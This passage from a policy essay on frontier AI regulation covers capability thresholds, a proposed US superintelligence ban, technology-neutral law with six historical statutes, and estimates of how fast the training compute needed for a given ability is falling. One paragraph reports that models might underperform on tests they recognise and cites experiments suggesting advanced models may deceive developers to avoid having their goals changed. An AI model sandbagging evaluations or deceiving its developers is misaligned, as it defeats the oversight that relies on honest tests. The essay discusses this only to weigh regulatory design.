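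*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, advises policymakers to make it possible to change what a threshold measures as well as its number. A capability definition makes such changes easier to justify because it starts from the harm, but the agency must make a technical judgement each time it updates the list.

### Banning precursor traits

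The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban building AI systems with certain capabilities. It has not become law. Their summary of the bill gives two definitions of superintelligence. One covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The other covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

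The bill also tries to stop development before that point by banning any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, a single trait is enough, and the ban covers possessing or funding such a system as well as developing it. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

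Reason objects that the ban would cover AI that people already use. The sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that can automate it.

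The sponsors may not think this is a mistake. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders's office, they also call for a pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, so they intend to interrupt current work. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The broader bill uses that term once, without defining it.

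The research trait is also hard to define because it depends partly on who has the model. METR was measuring progress at a company with thousands of skilled staff and enormous numbers of chips. The same model might hardly speed up research at a small university laboratory that can't afford to run the experiments it suggests. An inspector would have to decide whether the trait belongs to the model alone or to the model in a particular laboratory. A wrong decision could lead to a prosecution under this bill, whereas under a reporting law it would only mean that someone had to file an unnecessary report or failed to file a required one.

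### What a capability trigger needs from tests

All these capability rules need a way to find out what a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour evidence-based policy, nevertheless refer to "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". One difficulty is that a score depends on how much effort the tester allows. Suppose a model completes a hacking task on one attempt in five. A tester who allows one attempt records a success rate of 20%. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, succeeds at least once with this probability:

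1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

Both figures are correct, so a threshold of 50% means little unless the law also specifies the number of attempts, the tools and the inference compute. A regulator could require testers to match the resources of a serious attacker, but an attacker's resources change as inference gets cheaper.

A capability trigger also works only if a model performs as well as it can when tested. Even if the developer is honest, a model that recognises a test might underperform. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite early experiments suggesting that advanced models may deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though researchers disagree about what this implies for ordinary use. If models underperform on tests they recognise, the rule would fail for the models best at recognising tests, which are likely to be the most capable.

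The results also have to arrive in time, which is hardest for duties such as securing the weights. Developers can test partly trained models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that abilities are hardest to establish during training and may not be settled until it ends. A regulator could instead presume that a company's next model will be at least as capable as its last one, but this doesn't help with a newcomer's first model.

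Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to capability triggers is that if a company owes duties only once it finds a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look. Governments currently rely on these companies for much of what they know about AI risks. Supporters of capability triggers can answer that the tests should be compulsory, but then the law needs another way to decide who must run them, such as a compute threshold or a spending trigger. Heim and Koessler therefore call it "misguided" to argue over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds. They see capability thresholds as a supplement that may become more important later.

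A law could, for example, require every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research to test its models and strictly secure any that show a dangerous ability. Those companies could no longer avoid the security requirement by not testing, but nobody would have to test the start-up's distilled model. Ball and Ramakrishnan cautiously suggest that legislators might also impose duties on developers of any size whose models clearly show a highly dangerous ability. Outside researchers or police could supply the evidence, though if the model's weights were published, thousands of people might already have downloaded them by then.

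## The case for technology-neutral law, tested on earlier technologies

Compute thresholds, spending triggers and capability tests all single out advanced AI for separate rules. Technology-neutral law instead regulates a harm, a use or an outcome, whatever technology is behind it. Fraud law, for example, applies whether a swindler writes letters, telephones pensioners or runs a chatbot, so legislators don't have to amend it when swindlers change tools. An AI law of this kind wouldn't depend on facts about training runs, so it wouldn't go out of date when developers changed how they train models.

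### What lawyers mean by neutrality

Legal scholars debated technology neutrality in the 2000s, when governments were writing rules for the internet. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, pointed out that its supporters used the word to mean several things, and asked whether it was "as desirable as motherhood and apple pie". A legislator may want to regulate the effects of conduct, to treat online and offline behaviour alike, to avoid favouring one of several competing technologies, or to write a law that lasts. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, take this list of aims from Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* A law can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. For example, a rule that favours no car brake on the market may still be a poor fit for a future car that avoids collisions by other means.

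*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) rewrites a car-safety rule in increasingly general terms. The first version requires anti-lock brakes, which excludes other brakes that work equally well. A legislator could instead require every car to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road. That rule treats all brakes equally, but a car whose radar warns of hazards earlier might fail the test and still be just as safe. The most general version is a duty to "act so as to preserve human life", which covers every possible car but gives manufacturers no guidance on what to build.

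Bennett Moses therefore advises legislators to write laws around the most general goal that still works as a rule. For AI, the wording might range from "trained with more than 10^26 operations", through "able to help an amateur make a biological weapon", to "do not cause a catastrophe".

A technology-neutral rule can be precise. Crootof and Ard contrast a ban on noise above 50 decibels at night, which is neutral and exact, with an order to use leaf blowers courteously, which is specific to one technology but vague. Still, general wording often makes the law less certain. Koops wants legislators to write laws that are abstract enough to last and concrete enough for people to know what they require. The balance should depend partly on how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need clear rules. Koops suggests combining abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically.

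Legislators sometimes have no workable neutral option. When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, broadcasters could avoid interfering with one another only by using different frequencies, so the law granted exclusive rights to frequencies. Engineers later found ways for several transmitters to share a frequency, using techniques that date back to the 1940s. Bennett Moses concludes that the rule lost much of its justification, but doesn't blame the legislators of 1927, who could not have written a rule that was both neutral and effective.

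### Liability and use-based rules for AI

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators should pass very few AI statutes. Members of Congress proposed more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, and Dickinson sees them as part of a pattern dating back to the printing press, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. Judges can already award compensation for injuries, enforce contracts and punish fraud, and they can apply existing legal principles to new facts one case at a time. Legislators who act early have to guess where the technology is going. Large companies then influence the rules in their own favour, and slow procedures keep the rules in place after the guess has proved wrong. Dickinson accepts that the law must sometimes change, but wants changes to be "rare, modest, and general".

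Some recent liability laws and bills also avoid assumptions about how the technology is built. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for injuries from defective software whether or not it uses machine learning. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would apply product-liability principles to AI systems. A victim's claim under the act wouldn't depend on how much compute the developer had used, though Dickinson might object to a special statute for AI.

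Liability is a weak deterrent when a company could cause far more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $5 billion releases a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $5 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on a precaution that removed the risk. Compulsory insurance would help, up to the amount that insurers could pay.

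Use-based rules have a different weakness, which showed while the EU was drafting the AI Act. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by purpose, such as hiring or policing. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and people used the same model to write essays, debug code and ask about their symptoms, so it had no single purpose to classify. The proposal would have covered a hiring tool that ran on ChatGPT, but it wasn't written with the developer of the underlying model in mind. France, Germany and Italy still argued in November 2023 that the act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself, but the final act includes duties for general-purpose models, along with the 10^25 threshold.

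Legislators could also ban an outcome directly, for instance by forbidding the release of any model that could help someone kill thousands of people. According to *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015), such performance standards are a poor choice where officials can't easily check compliance and the risk is high. Small companies may also find them harder to follow than an instruction to install a specific component, so some regulators add examples of technology that meets the standard.

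### Why a law might be better for going out of date

Paul Ohm, an American law professor, argued in 2010 that technology-specific surveillance laws have an overlooked advantage. They stop applying when people move to a new technology, so legislators have to reconsider the question. For example, a statute might let the police tap only telephones. When suspects switch to the internet, the police have to ask Congress for a new power, and Congress has to debate it. Under a statute that covered every means of communication, police powers would grow without a vote whenever people adopted a new one.

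Crootof and Ard add that this works like an expiry date, except that legislators don't have to pick an arbitrary year. A law written with poor information also does less damage if it doesn't last. But they warn that legislators often fail to revise such laws, which leaves harmful conduct outside them.

Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, attacks neutrality from the side of copyright. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", so it applied to the internet before most people had heard of it. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, sets out Greenberg's four objections:

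- Congress can't predict what it will cost to apply an old rule to an invention it hasn't imagined.
- A general rule has wide, unclear edges, and companies may spend years in court over them because Congress thinks the law needs no updating.
- The outcome depends on which older technology a judge compares the new one to. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, yet courts found different legal grounds against them.
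- Extending old rights to new businesses tends to protect the companies that already hold those rights.

Greenberg would instead have Congress list categories of technology in which copyright owners have exclusive rights, and let an agency decide whether a new technology belongs in one. Companies whose technology fits no category would usually pay a fee that the agency sets, and copyright owners couldn't shut them down. Linford agrees with most of the criticism but doubts the remedy, because the categories would also have unclear boundaries, and copyright owners might have to wait for the agency's decision to know whether they had any right.

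Neutral wording therefore moves the hard decision about a new technology from legislators to judges, prosecutors and regulators, as Crootof and Ard explain. These officials decide later and case by case, when they can see what the technology does, but voters have less influence over them than over legislators.

### Six statutes and how they aged

The table gives the dates for six laws affected by a technology their drafters hadn't planned for. The laws are hand-picked, so they can't show how often technology-specific laws fail. Lawyers remember most of them because of a lawsuit or a long campaign for reform, and laws that work attract less attention. Measuring a failure rate would require listing every technology law that certain legislatures passed in, say, 1990 and following all of them.

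| Law | Passed | What changed | First response | Later repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Digital Signature Act | 1995 | Businesses preferred simpler signatures | 2000, Congress | Utah repealed it in 2006 |
| US stored-email rule (180 days) | 1986 | Webmail with large archives | 2010, appeals court | Bills in Congress stalled |
| US Audio Home Recording Act | 1992 | Music files on computers | 1999, appeals court | None |
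| US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act | 1984 | Chip layouts became harder to copy | None | None |
| EU directive on genetically modified organisms | 2001 | Gene editing | 2018, EU Court of Justice | Negotiators agreed a reform in 2025 |
| US Video Privacy Protection Act | 1988 | Streaming | 2012, trial court | Congress updated the consent rules in 2013 |

#### Signatures and stored email

Utah was the first American state to give digital signatures legal force. The term refers here to a particular technique, in which the signer uses a secret key to produce a code that anyone can check with a matching public key. Utah's act set up a system of licensed companies to vouch for who owned which key, because its drafters assumed that online business would need such a system. But most businesses were content with passwords, typed names and buttons marked "I agree".

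Congress took the neutral approach five years later in the E-SIGN Act. It defines an electronic signature as any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign, and it limits states' freedom to give one signing technology a higher legal status than others. The definition covers signing with a finger on a tablet screen, which hardly anyone did for contracts in 2000. But it also covers typed names, which are easy to forge. Utah's act presumed certified signatures were genuine, whereas under E-SIGN the parties may have to prove in court who typed a name.

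Neutral wording can also miss a new kind of technology. *On technology neutral policies for e–identity*, which examines British identity policy, gives the example of zero-knowledge systems, which let people prove a fact about themselves, such as being over 18, without revealing who they are.

Under the stored-email rule in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, investigators needed a warrant to make a provider hand over email stored for up to 180 days, but for older messages they needed only a subpoena or a court order, which are easier to get. In 1986 people usually downloaded their messages and storage was expensive, so Congress assumed that anyone who left a message on a provider's computer for six months had abandoned it. Hotmail launched a decade later, and the American law firm ZwillGen dates Yahoo's email service to 1997 and Gmail to 2004. People began to keep years of correspondence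 online, and the rule gave most of it the weaker protection.

A federal appeals court dealt with the problem in *United States v. Warshak* in December 2010. It held that people reasonably expect their email to stay private, so the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant however old the message is. The ruling binds federal courts in only four states, but the largest email companies began demanding warrants nationwide. The solution came from a general rule adopted in 1791, which supports Dickinson's faith in old principles, although it took 24 years.

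Congress was slower. A Senate committee voted to close the gap some 26 years after the act had opened it, according to Disruptive Competition Project's *ECPA And The High Cost of Tech Short-Sightedness*. The House passed a bill 419 to 0 in 2016, but the Senate never voted on it. Some agencies wanted to keep the old rule. An official from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces financial law, was preparing to defend easier access to older messages for civil agencies, according to NextTV's *Privacy Groups Push ECPA E-Mail Reform*. In March 2026, Cooper's *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* still called for technology-neutral rules. Relying on courts has drawbacks too. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* notes that judges struggle to decide what people can reasonably expect to keep private while technology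 is changing, and that Congress can protect more than the constitutional minimum.

#### Music players and chip layouts

In the early 1990s, record companies worried about digital tape, which makes perfect copies. The Audio Home Recording Act required manufacturers to build recorders that could not copy a copy, and to pay a levy on recorders and blank tapes. In return, consumers could record music for their own use without risking a lawsuit. Congress assumed that people would copy music on machines made mainly for that purpose.

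In 1998 Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a pocket player that held up to about an hour of music from the owner's computer. The record industry sued and lost. In June 1999 the appeals court held that the act covered only devices that copy from digital music recordings, and that a computer's hard drive didn't count as one because it also holds programs and other data. Bennett Moses observes that the act has since failed to compensate copyright owners for the vast amount of copying over the internet.

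Congress never fixed the act, and record companies sued Napster and its successors under general copyright law. Ohm could reasonably count this as a success. If Congress had written "any device that can copy music", every computer and telephone might have needed copy controls and owed the levy, and nobody in 1992 had considered whether that was sensible.

The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act gives the layout of a chip ten years of protection. In the early 1980s a competitor could photograph a chip layer by layer and copy it for far less than the original design had cost. Chips then grew much more complicated, and a layout that suited one factory's process would rarely work in another. Few cases have reached the appeals courts, and Bennett Moses lists the act among laws that matter less than their drafters expected. Its definitions still fit modern chips, but the threat mostly went away,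 so nobody had much reason to repair the law. The act may also have deterred some copying.

#### Gene-edited crops

Whether the EU directive on genetically modified organisms applies to a plant depends on how a breeder changed its genes, not on the plant's traits. The directive exempts mutagenesis, which in 2001 mostly meant exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping any useful mutants. Breeders had done this for decades without obvious harm. From 2012, scientists could use the gene-editing method CRISPR to make a chosen change at a chosen place in a plant's genes. Some of these changes could also have arisen by chance.

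The EU's Court of Justice ruled in July 2018 that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record. A plant with one deliberate change therefore needed full authorisation, while a plant with thousands of random mutations from radiation did not. The court was judging the method rather than the plant, though it had reason for caution because new methods might carry new risks.

The Commission proposed a reform in July 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2025. The Commission's proposal would have treated a plant much like a conventional one if it had no more than 20 genetic changes of certain kinds. That test is closer to what matters than the old one, but the limit of 20 is a new technical threshold that may become outdated too.

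#### Video rentals

Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act after a newspaper published a list of films rented by the family of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. The act restricts what businesses that rent, sell or deliver "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials" may disclose about their customers' viewing. In 2012 a federal court in California held that the act covered the streaming service Hulu, because Congress had wanted to keep people's viewing private whatever the format.

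The act has lasted, but it now reaches businesses that Congress wasn't thinking of in 1988. Viewers have sued news sites and sports leagues that show video clips and share visitors' data with Meta. The act allows at least $2,500 in damages per person, so a claim on behalf of a million visitors could come to $2.5 billion. Courts have disagreed about who counts as a customer and which data identify someone. Greenberg complained about this kind of uncertainty, and it arose here even though the statute names a particular technology.

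### Which wording lasted

E-SIGN depends on a person's intention to sign, and the Video Privacy Protection Act depends on a record of what somebody watched. Congress cared about both directly. The rules that aged worse used proxies. They treated six months on a server as a sign of abandonment, and a plant's breeding method as a sign of its danger. Training compute is also a proxy for what a model can do.

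Courts can adapt a law's words to new technology more easily than its numbers. A judge can decide that a stream is "similar" to a cassette, but not that a message has been in storage for less than 180 days when it has been there for 200. The *Warshak* court could ignore the number only because the Constitution overrode it, and a court would have no obvious constitutional reason to read 10^26 operations as 10^25. Export-control limits on fast computers were just as rigid.

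Legislators could add "or similar" to a compute definition, as the early version of SB 1047 did, but some developers then wouldn't know whether the law applied to them. Crootof and Ard consider precision especially important in criminal law, where people may lose their liberty.

Neutral wording can also hide an assumption. Property law once gave landowners the air above their land "up to the heavens". The rule mentioned no technology and caused little trouble until aeroplanes arrived. Crootof and Ard report that American courts then set it aside. AI agents may expose a similar assumption in fraud law, which generally requires an intention to deceive. That intention could be hard to find if an agent misleads a customer and neither its developer nor its user wanted it to.

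The stored-email rule is awkward for Ohm's argument. Though specific and out of date, it stayed in force and kept giving investigators easier access, and some of the agencies that benefited defended it. An outdated law probably gets legislators' attention only if it hurts somebody with influence. Developers whose harmless models exceed a compute threshold will complain, but those whose dangerous models fall below it benefit and have no reason to ask for a change. Lobbying is therefore more likely to raise a threshold than to lower it.

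Bennett Moses proposes that the legislature set a general goal and leave the technical details to an expert agency, which can usually change them faster. In 2007 American agencies could also rely on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned it in June 2024. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to set a technical number, but the agency can no longer count on judges to accept its reading of a vague word.

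## How fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling

The stored-email rule took about a decade to go out of date. A compute threshold can do so much sooner, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in about two years at the slowest of these rates, and in less than seven months at the fastest.

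### How researchers measure it

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and it scores 70% on a test. A year later, another developer reaches 70% with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed for that score has fallen by a factor of five.

Real data are much messier, because few developers publish their training compute and a test stops being useful once most models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, describes two ways to estimate the rate anyway. Researchers can choose a level of ability, find the models that each reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them. Or they can fit one equation that relates ability to compute and time across many models.

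Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the equation route with 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form, they assumed that

loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective tokens)^β

where A, B, α and β are constants. Effective parameters and tokens grow at a steady rate every year, even if the actual numbers stay the same, because better methods get more out of each. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the two growth rates together give the rate for compute. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3, and the interval runs from 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this study for its figure of 2 to 6.

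The study's data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so they leave out reasoning models. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Anson Ho now calls "clearly false". According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine, or raise it substantially.

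Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher drew a trend line to show how quickly the smallest training run that reached it had shrunk. The compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and almost 30,000 a year, depending on the level. The median was 16, and a weighted average gave 57, which Scher rounded to 60. Taking other evidence into account, Scher guessed 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

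Scher's figures are higher partly because benchmark scores include gains from post-training, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about Anthropic's models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The measure that Ho and colleagues used would show almost no progress across those models.

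Several other estimates are close to 3, but they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 2024 result beside a guess of 4 by Anthropic's chief executive and a figure of 3 from the falling price of AI answers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that the source of the price figure separates cheaper hardware, worth a factor of about 1.3 a year, from better methods, worth about 3. But those are prices for running a model, which can fall without the model becoming cheaper to train, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

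Anson Ho's best guess in 2026 is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 10 a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho acknowledges that the guess isn't firm.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher measured how soon developers can match an existing ability with less compute. Catching up in this way is usually easier than reaching an ability that no model has yet, because followers know that the ability can be reached, may know how, and can train on the leader's outputs.

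The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one level of the index, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. Scher points out that training methods had not improved tenfold in that week.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama model. Scher repeated the analysis without them, and the average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted the correction but still thought the method unreliable, because small choices changed the answer so much. He also suggested separate estimates for catching up with inefficient leaders and with efficient ones. Their forecasts were still close when they predicted how little compute would match, a year later, the score of a DeepSeek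 model that had used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction. Shah expected true progress to be slower, since developers train newer models to do well on benchmarks.

At the frontier, compute seems to matter more than better methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most frontier progress to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers. Methods that all developers shared improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Below the frontier, better methods had their largest effects, and some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same ability.

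The main weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that other developers can catch up to a dangerous model while using less compute than the threshold. Progress at the frontier matters more for a rule that examines the largest training runs each year.

### Whether small developers get the same gains

A single yearly rate implies that a new method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They undid a small modern language model's improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with the older design, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for better data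 and other changes they couldn't test, the total gain stayed below 100 times. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a gain of about 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues then looked for changes that help more as training runs grow. They compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. When they set an easy target for the loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. With a harder target, which takes a larger run to reach, it needed 29 times as much. They extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the size of a typical notable training run in 2023, and added two smaller factors:

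352 (transformers) × 3.7 (a better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The compute needed for a given ability has been falling by a factor of about 2.1 a year, and most of that fall comes from two changes that help only in large training runs. A developer whose runs stayed at 10^16 FLOP would have become perhaps 20 times more efficient in a decade, a smaller gain than the one from better chips.

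*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this idea. In this version, ability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the available methods (A). With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 20 then adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

If large runs do benefit more, dangerous abilities will take longer to reach small developers than a single rate suggests, and a compute threshold would stay useful for longer. But the evidence comes from tiny models of at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP for the older design, so the trend has to hold over about five further orders of magnitude, and the legal thresholds are higher still. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test better training data, which Anson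 Ho suspects accounts for much of the progress. Models improved in the year before the 2026 essay although training compute hardly grew, and better data explains that more easily than methods that need scale do.

### What the rates do to a threshold

President Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. No model had used that much compute, so take a hypothetical ability that would have needed exactly 10^26 FLOP with the methods of the time. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then

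compute needed after t years = 10^26 / r^t

The table applies this to four rates. The last column uses Heim and Koessler's estimate that renting chips for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million.

| Yearly factor | Where it comes from | Needed in October 2024 | Needed in October 2026 | Chip rental for the 2026 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $2.6 million |
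| 10 | Epoch AI's essay | 10^25 | 10^23 | $70,000 |
| 20 | Scher's own guess | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 | $9,000 |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | $320 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could now reach the ability without crossing the EU's threshold for systemic risk or California's higher one. At a factor of 10, the model would only just reach the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model.

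The last row is not believable. It implies that anyone with $320 could train a model more capable than any that existed in October 2023, with less compute than OpenAI used, by outside estimates, to train GPT-2 in 2019. Scher didn't claim that the rate would hold for three years, and there are several reasons in the data to doubt that it would.

The steepest trend lines cover short periods. Scher's data span less than seven months at the ability level where the compute requirement seemed to fall almost 30,000-fold a year. The best long series starts in March 2023 with GPT-4, which scored just above 20 on the index, and ends in July 2025. Over those 28 months, the compute needed to score 20 fell about 8.6-fold a year.

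Some gains also happen only once. A developer that starts filtering its training data, or teaches its models to reason before answering, may save a lot of compute that year, but it can't get the same saving again by doing the same thing the next year.

Even a factor of 10 a year looks doubtful over a longer period. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times as efficient. Anson Ho finds this hard to explain by algorithms alone, because the two designs are fairly similar. For a law that legislators might leave unchanged for three years, a factor of between 3 and 10 a year seems reasonable for planning. Over those three years, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of between 27 and 1,000.

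Progress may have sped up in 2026, however. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so this speedup doesn't give a yearly factor like those in the table. According to Radar Digital, progress on measures of the models' abilities did not speed up as much.

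### Anthropic's disclosure

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

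If this is right, California's definition of a frontier model excludes some models that were at the frontier in 2026. The European threshold would still cover them if their training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

McCandlish did not give a total for any model or explain how Anthropic counts. The word "most" also allows for large exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the training compute of leading models, thinks the statement is compatible with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Nesov was replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), which reports McCandlish's clarification that the figures include post-training.

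A raw count of operations also treats 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic as the same, although chips can do 8-bit arithmetic faster. Nesov earlier guessed that training one generation of Claude models took 3 × 10^26 operations at 8 bits, but now suspects that Anthropic used fewer operations at 16 bits. Outside estimates of secret training runs can apparently be off by several times.

Anthropic had a reason to make the statement, since it makes the company's engineers look good, but it also supports a rule that would burden Anthropic. The company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold may affect it more than most.

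David Sacks's figure of about 10^27 FLOP for leading models seems to contradict this. EconoTimes doesn't say which models he meant or where the number came from. Both claims could be true, because McCandlish was describing most of one company's models and Sacks was describing the leaders in general. Two developers would then be getting similar abilities from amounts of compute that differ by a factor of ten or more, which is well within the 61-fold difference that *Is there "Secret Sauce"* reports.

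Google DeepMind explained its own progress differently. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for a model released in October, states in a heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The company attributed the model's unusually high score to more compute and greater organisational investment, Decrypt reported that month. McCandlish also considers compute an important foundation for AI research.

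These accounts are compatible if more compute still improves any one developer's models but has become a poor way to compare models from different developers. Developers with the best methods could then build more capable models before reaching a compute threshold. The threshold would most burden developers who use more chips to make up for weaker methods, though their models may be no more dangerous.

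### Learning from less data

A larger drop in compute could come from better sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of data. People are far more sample-efficient than language models. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times that number. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because children also learn by seeing and touching things, and Llama 3 has learned far more facts than a teenager, but these differences probably don't explain all of it.

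Machines have come to need less data to learn a task. Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that the best sample efficiency in reinforcement learning on video games and simulated robots doubled every 5 to 18 months. Later in 2021, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, by Ye and colleagues, described EfficientZero, which beat the average human score on a standard set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play per game.

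In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. They repeated the data many times, used unusually strong measures to stop the models memorising it, and averaged the predictions of several models. The ordinary training recipe would have needed about five times as much data to do as well. They then trained a single model, an eighth of the averaged models' combined size, that kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

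Kim and colleagues saved data by using more compute, so their result doesn't help anyone stay below a compute threshold. In the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, a token counts every time the model trains on it. Twenty passes over 200 million tokens take as much compute as one pass over 4 billion, and training several models multiplies the total again. Data savings weaken a threshold only if the system learns more from each pass, so that the total number of operations falls too.

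The human brain suggests that this is possible. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that matching the brain's abilities would take between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second, and thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so a person's learning up to the age of 20 would take

10^15 × 6.3 × 10^8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

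Even with the highest figure in Carlsmith's range, the total is 6 × 10^25, which is below the American and Korean thresholds. With the middle figure, the total is also well below the European threshold for systemic risk.

### A different kind of AI

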